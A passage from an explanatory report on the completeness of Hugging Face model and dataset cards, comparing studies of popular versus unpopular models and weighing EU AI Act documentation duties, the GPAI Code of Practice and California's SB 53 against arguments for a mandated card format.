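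The comparison doesn't show that model card authors overstated their scores. Almost none of them had said which data their scores came from, so the researchers compared each score with a result on different data from a similar field. Models generally do worse on unfamiliar text, so an author who honestly reported 0.90 on one set of reviews would count as overstating if the model got 0.75 on another.

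Another test, on 1,000 Reddit comments, has the same problem. The average F1 score was 0.74 in the cards and 0.41 on Reddit, but the comments were mostly political and full of slang and sarcasm. The four people who labelled them agreed only moderately (0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement), which limits how well any model could do.

Showing that card authors overstate their scores would require rerunning the models on the authors' own test data, and the cards rarely contain enough information to do that. The study does show that users should not expect a score in a card to hold for their own data, and that they usually can't find out what data the score came from.

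### Do popular models have better cards?

Some researchers find that popular models have clearly better cards, and others find almost no relation. Two further studies bear on the question. Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, took the 15,000 most popular models and compared the top 1,000 with the bottom 1,000. They had GPT-4 check each card for five sections and gave equal weight to a count of the available metadata. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, used 66,909 models collected on 28 February 2026. The results line up as follows:

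| Study | Models compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Top 100 and all cards | Limitations section | 39% against 17.4% |
| Jones and colleagues | Top and bottom 1,000 of 15,000 | Five sections plus metadata | Significantly better at the top |
| Wu and colleagues | Top 10% and bottom 80% of 66,909 | Length, code, links and other features | Longer cards at the top, small effect |
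| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 sentiment classifiers | Share of 39 elements fully covered | Strong correlation (0.62) |
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | More and less downloaded halves of the sample | Content under each heading | Mostly moderate differences in five sections |
| Bhat and colleagues | Top 100 and ranks 101 to 370 | 22 yes/no questions | No significant difference |
| Chae and colleagues | Within the top 500 | Number of safety keywords | Almost no relation |

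The two studies that found no relation compared popular models with other popular models. A relation that is clear across the whole Hub can easily disappear in such a narrow group. The sample of sentiment classifiers covers a wider range of popularity, even though it contains only the top 500. The first 100 models in that small field take over 99.99% of the downloads, so the sample runs from heavily used models to almost unused ones.

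The null results also don't rule out a relation near the top, though it may be weak. Bhat and colleagues had only 20 cards from the top 100 and 30 from the lower ranks. If the true shares with a Limitations section were 39% and 20%, as Liang and colleagues found for the top 100 and the next 900, the expected counts would be about 8 of 20 and 6 of 30. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Chae and colleagues had more models, but they counted loose keywords.

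Within the top 500, the number of safety keywords in a card seems to depend more on the developer than on the model's popularity. Chae and colleagues found many more of these keywords in cards from Meta and Google than in those for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, which makes up 19.2% of the sample. This makes sense if a company uses much the same format for all its models, popular or not.

The most popular models' cards are better mostly in that they are longer and give more practical help, and the wider comparisons don't show that good cards make models popular, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. Wu and colleagues found a median of 451 words in the cards of the most downloaded models and 234 in those of the unpopular group. If you picked one card at random from each group, the popular model's card would be longer about 65% of the time. The popular models' cards also had more code examples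 and more links to papers and GitHub. The gap across the whole Hub may be wider, because Wu and colleagues excluded models with fewer than two likes, which alone cut their sample from 967,002 models to 66,909.

They did not measure whether popular cards are more open about weaknesses. A keyword check found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards. However, there was no matching check of unpopular cards, and the 18 were more than twice as long as the typical popular card.

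## What the evidence says for and against a mandated format

A law on model documentation can mandate content, which means developers must disclose certain facts but may arrange them as they like. It can also mandate format, which means the facts must appear under fixed headings or in fixed fields. Studies of Hugging Face cards found both missing facts and headings that differ from card to card. But those cards are voluntary, and most of the people who write them fall outside every law described below.

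### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places documentation duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, sets out four duties:

- keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models
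- give information to "downstream" companies that build the model into their own products
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content, following a template from the AI Office

Only the training summary has a mandated format. For the first two duties, annexes to the Act set minimum content. The list for authorities, on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page, applies "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The list for downstream companies, on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page, includes the model's tasks, acceptable use policy, licence, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. Article 53 requires documentation that gives downstream companies a good understanding of the model's limitations, but Annex XII has no separate item for limitations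 or bias. A provider could therefore complete every item in Annex XII without covering the subject that Hugging Face model cards most often omit.

The closest thing to an official model card is the Model Documentation Form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It has fixed fields, tick boxes and recommended lengths, such as 20 words on the architecture and 400 on the training process. Companies that sign the Code must record all the information in the Form, but they don't have to use the Form itself. Each field shows who is entitled to the information. For example, the AI Office gets the exact number of parameters, while national authorities and downstream companies get only a range. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing the information but doesn't require publication.

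Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta and Alibaba are not on the list, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that they do.

The AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

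Open-source providers are exempt from the first two duties if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public training summary. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, and report incidents. A separate section of Annex XI requires additional documentation from them, which the Code covers in its safety chapter rather than in the Model Documentation Form.

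California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has an even higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations, as Chae and colleagues note. As enacted in 2025, it requires developers to publish a transparency report on their websites before or when they release a new frontier model. The law specifies the report's content but not its format, and developers may include it in a system card or model card.

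| Rule | What it fixes | Who receives the document | Hugging Face authors it could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53 and Annex XI | Content | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Providers of general-purpose models, unless exempt as open source |
| Article 53 and Annex XII | Content | Downstream companies | The same |
| Training summary | Content and format | The public | Providers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones |
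| Model Documentation Form | Content for signatories; the format is optional | Depends on the field | Signatories of the Code |
| Extra EU documentation for systemic-risk models | Content | AI Office and national authorities, on request | A few large developers |
| SB 53 | Content | The public | A few large developers |

The number of Hugging Face authors with these duties is uncertain, but they must be a tiny share, because most people on the Hub do not train general-purpose models. Many train models for a single task, such as classifying sentiment. Even among the 500 most downloaded models, Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, so many of their providers could probably claim the EU exemption. Another 17.8% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use, like the licence for Meta's Llama, and these may not qualify. A developer who becomes a provider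 by modifying someone else's general-purpose model has to document only the modification under the Code.

### What fixed fields would add

The argument for some kind of mandate starts from the failure of voluntary templates. Most cards still contain nothing specific about risk. Bhat and colleagues conclude that "top-down aspiration alone is insufficient" to improve documentation. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues infer that current practice either fails to meet users' needs or lacks adequate enforcement.

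The main argument for a mandated format is that it would make model cards easier to compare. A regulator or buyer can't easily compare hundreds of cards that use 97 different labels for information about usage. *AI Transparency Atlas* therefore proposes 20 to 30 core fields for all "high-impact" models, including intended use, exact benchmark names, broad types of training data and known areas of risk. Developers would have to publish these fields as JSON, a text format that programs can read, alongside their usual documents. The EU's Form also has fixed fields, but it is a Word document and signatories don't have to publish it.

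*AI Transparency Atlas* rejects purely voluntary guidelines because they give developers little incentive to follow them. But it also advises against an immediate global regulatory standard, because countries regulate differently and AI changes faster than governments can agree. Attempting one now could lead to stagnation or a standard set at the lowest common level.

Chae and colleagues want mechanisms that "enforce baseline disclosure requirements", regardless of a model's popularity or developer. They propose a "safety card" for open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The card would show which earlier models influenced the model, including through synthetic training data, and how the model behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. They rely mostly on self-regulation and on platforms such as Hugging Face, rather than on legislation, and they warn developers that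 weak voluntary documentation may bring more burdensome rules.

Differing headings are now a weaker reason for legislation, because software can rearrange cards. One of the two tools in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* moved the text of 48 Hugging Face cards into a standard template. It lost 4.5% of the individual facts in the median card and misplaced content in only 1.9% of sections and subsections. The grading system in *AI Transparency Atlas* searched scattered public documents on 50 models for less than $3 in total. A regulator could use such tools on documents in any layout, though even a 4.5% loss might be too much for legal purposes.

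Software cannot find a fact that the developer never disclosed, but an empty fixed field makes the omission obvious. Without a box marked "known limitations", a reader of a free-form card may not notice that the subject is missing.

Common headings also don't make results comparable, since two developers can both fill in "Evaluation" with scores from different benchmarks. The EU's Form is more specific about energy use, which providers report in megawatt-hours to at least two significant figures, with an explanation of how they measured it. Article 53 also lets the Commission set measurement methods for some of the Annex XI information, so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". For limitations and bias, shared tests would probably help comparison more than shared headings.

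### Dataset cards with ready-made headings

One objection to a mandated format is that authors will leave fixed headings empty or fill them with boilerplate. Dataset cards offer a partial test of this, because Hugging Face gave their authors a full set of headings early on.

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues read a random sample of 321 non-empty dataset cards from July 2022. They write that Hugging Face "enforces" its standard for these cards, and they found no top-level section missing. But many sections had no content:

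| Section of the dataset card | Cards with full or partial content |
|---|---|
| Dataset Description | 68% |
| Dataset Structure | 67% |
| Additional Information | 46% |
| Dataset Creation | 17% |
| Considerations for Using the Data | 9% |

The last two sections cover where the data came from, who labelled it, and its social impact, biases and other limitations. Only 12% of the cards had information about the annotators. So authors mostly described the files and skipped the harder questions, much as they do in model cards.

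*Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* describes Hugging Face as only encouraging contributors to replace the placeholders, with no penalty for leaving a section blank, so "enforces" is probably too strong a word. The 9% therefore shows what happens when the format is fixed but the content is optional, whereas a law could require both.

The headings may even have helped a little. In the same study, only 0.3% of model cards (one in 378) had an Ethical Considerations section, and the same share had Caveats and Recommendations. The figure for Considerations for Using the Data in dataset cards was 9%. The comparison is rough because that category is broader and people who publish datasets may differ from people who publish models.

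In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed all 7,433 non-empty dataset cards on the Hub as of March 2023. Their software looked for the exact titles of the five suggested sections and checked for content beneath them. All five sections had content in 86.0% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, but in only 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded.

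The first figure shows that people can complete a fixed format, at least for important datasets, but not that the owners did so. *Reusable Templates* notes that the people who added datasets to Hugging Face's library and wrote the cards were not always the people who had created the data. The sections on limitations were also short, with Considerations for Using the Data making up only 2.1% of the text in the top 100 cards.

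Lang Oreamuno and colleagues also looked for an effect of popularity by comparing the more and less downloaded halves of their sample, and found no significant difference for dataset cards. The two results are compatible if careful documentation is concentrated among the few most downloaded datasets. In the data that Yang and colleagues used, 82 of 24,065 datasets accounted for 80% of downloads, so a random sample of 321 would contain few or none of them.

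Dataset cards also show how a fixed format can leave out something useful. About a third of the cards (33.2%) had a usage section, which the template didn't include, and Yang and colleagues recommend adding it to the template. If the law had fixed the template, authors could presumably still have added the section, but programs that read only the official fields would have missed it. Legislators can reduce this problem by making the list of required fields easy to change. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission amend Annexes XI and XII as technology develops.

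### Prompting authors as they work

Bhat and colleagues tested whether software could get people to write about ethics. Their tool, DocML, adds a panel to JupyterLab, where data scientists write code and notes side by side. The panel shows the model card sections from the 2019 proposal, explains each one when the user points at it, and links to good examples. The tool warns about empty sections when the user exports the card.

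The researchers recruited 16 people who had shared a model before and randomly gave half of them the tool. Everyone received an unfinished card containing three deliberate inconsistencies with the code. In the first task, participants chose between two models and completed the documentation. In the second, they built a new model and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical content, compared with none of the eight without it. One wrote about sensitive features in the data and the model's possible impact on two groups, and the other two noted that the model used race and ethnicity. But the tool did not make the cards more accurate. Seven of the eight people with DocML fixed only one of the three inconsistencies, as did six of the eight without it.

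With only 16 people, the result could be due to chance. If three of them would have written about ethics anyway, all three would be in the group with the tool one time in ten (56 of the 560 ways to pick three people from 16). The researchers also told both groups about model cards beforehand and observed them for only about an hour.

The experiment suggests that it may matter when an author sees a heading. The people using DocML saw each heading, with an explanation, while they were still working on the model and could look into the answer. Someone who fills in a form after training may no longer have the time or the data to do so. A legal deadline at release would not solve this by itself, but a developer who knows about the form in advance can plan for it.

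### Cost and automatic writing

*Reusable Templates* warns that standardization may make publishing harder for inexperienced or underfunded researchers. In Liang and colleagues' download experiment, writing a card took 40 minutes on average. At that rate, rewriting the 461,181 cards that Rao and colleagues collected would take about 307,000 hours, or roughly 150 years of full-time work for one person. This estimate excludes the time needed to test each model for bias.

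The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider object more generally that mandated disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform anyone and impose burdens of their own. Chae and colleagues reply that those failures mostly concern ordinary consumers, while the readers of model cards are technically skilled. This is a reasonable point about readers, but it does little to address the burden on a student who has to write the card. Exemptions address that burden better, and current law already includes them.

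Language models could do much of the writing. The second tool in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* writes a new card from a model's files and any associated paper. Of 48 generated cards, 26 (54%) were entirely correct, and the median among the rest was one inaccurate section. The tool was less successful at matching human authors on caveats and recommendations. It also depended heavily on research papers, which many hobbyists' models don't have. The 48 models were popular, and each already had a card of at least 1,000 words, so results for undocumented models would probably be worse.

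In *MetaGAI*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on a larger set of 2,541 entries, each linking a paper to its code and its Hugging Face page. The models had to write a model or dataset card from the paper alone. The best of them, a small open model from Alibaba, left out 21% of the fields in the reference model cards. It cost less than a quarter as much to run as the runner-up. On average, the ten models covered over 70% of the reference content for basic model details and performance, but under half for ethical considerations. Language models also largely produced the reference cards, with people checking samples, so the scores partly measure agreement between language models.

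Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to review. The language models they tested date from 2025, and current ones would probably miss less. But even a better language model cannot report the results of a bias test that nobody ran. An AI agent might now be able to run the test itself when the weights are public, though neither study tried this. Unless the missing tests are run, automatic writing makes it easier to fill in a mandated format, including with plausible boilerplate.

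### Hobbyists and large developers

Most of the evidence on missing content comes from people the law doesn't cover. Large developers write fuller documents. Company cards scored highest on 11 of the 22 questions Bhat and colleagues asked, and in *AI Transparency Atlas* the documentation of xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, compared with 40–65% for smaller providers. A low fill rate across the Hub is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI or Google would leave a required section blank.

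For large developers, the better argument for a fixed format is that they choose different tests and emphasize different risks, so readers struggle to compare their models. These developers have the resources to fill in a form, and there are few enough of them for a regulator to read the answers. A short set of public fields with agreed measurements would make the models easier to compare, and developers could keep their longer system cards for whatever the fields leave out.

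The same mandate would do almost nothing for the average Hugging Face card. Extending it to everyone who uploads a model would burden the people least able to comply, and the dataset cards suggest that many would leave the difficult sections empty unless someone checked. Hugging Face could reach these authors more easily than a regulator could. It already validates the licence field, and Chae and colleagues suggest that platforms could also verify documentation, award safety badges and make well-documented models easier to find.
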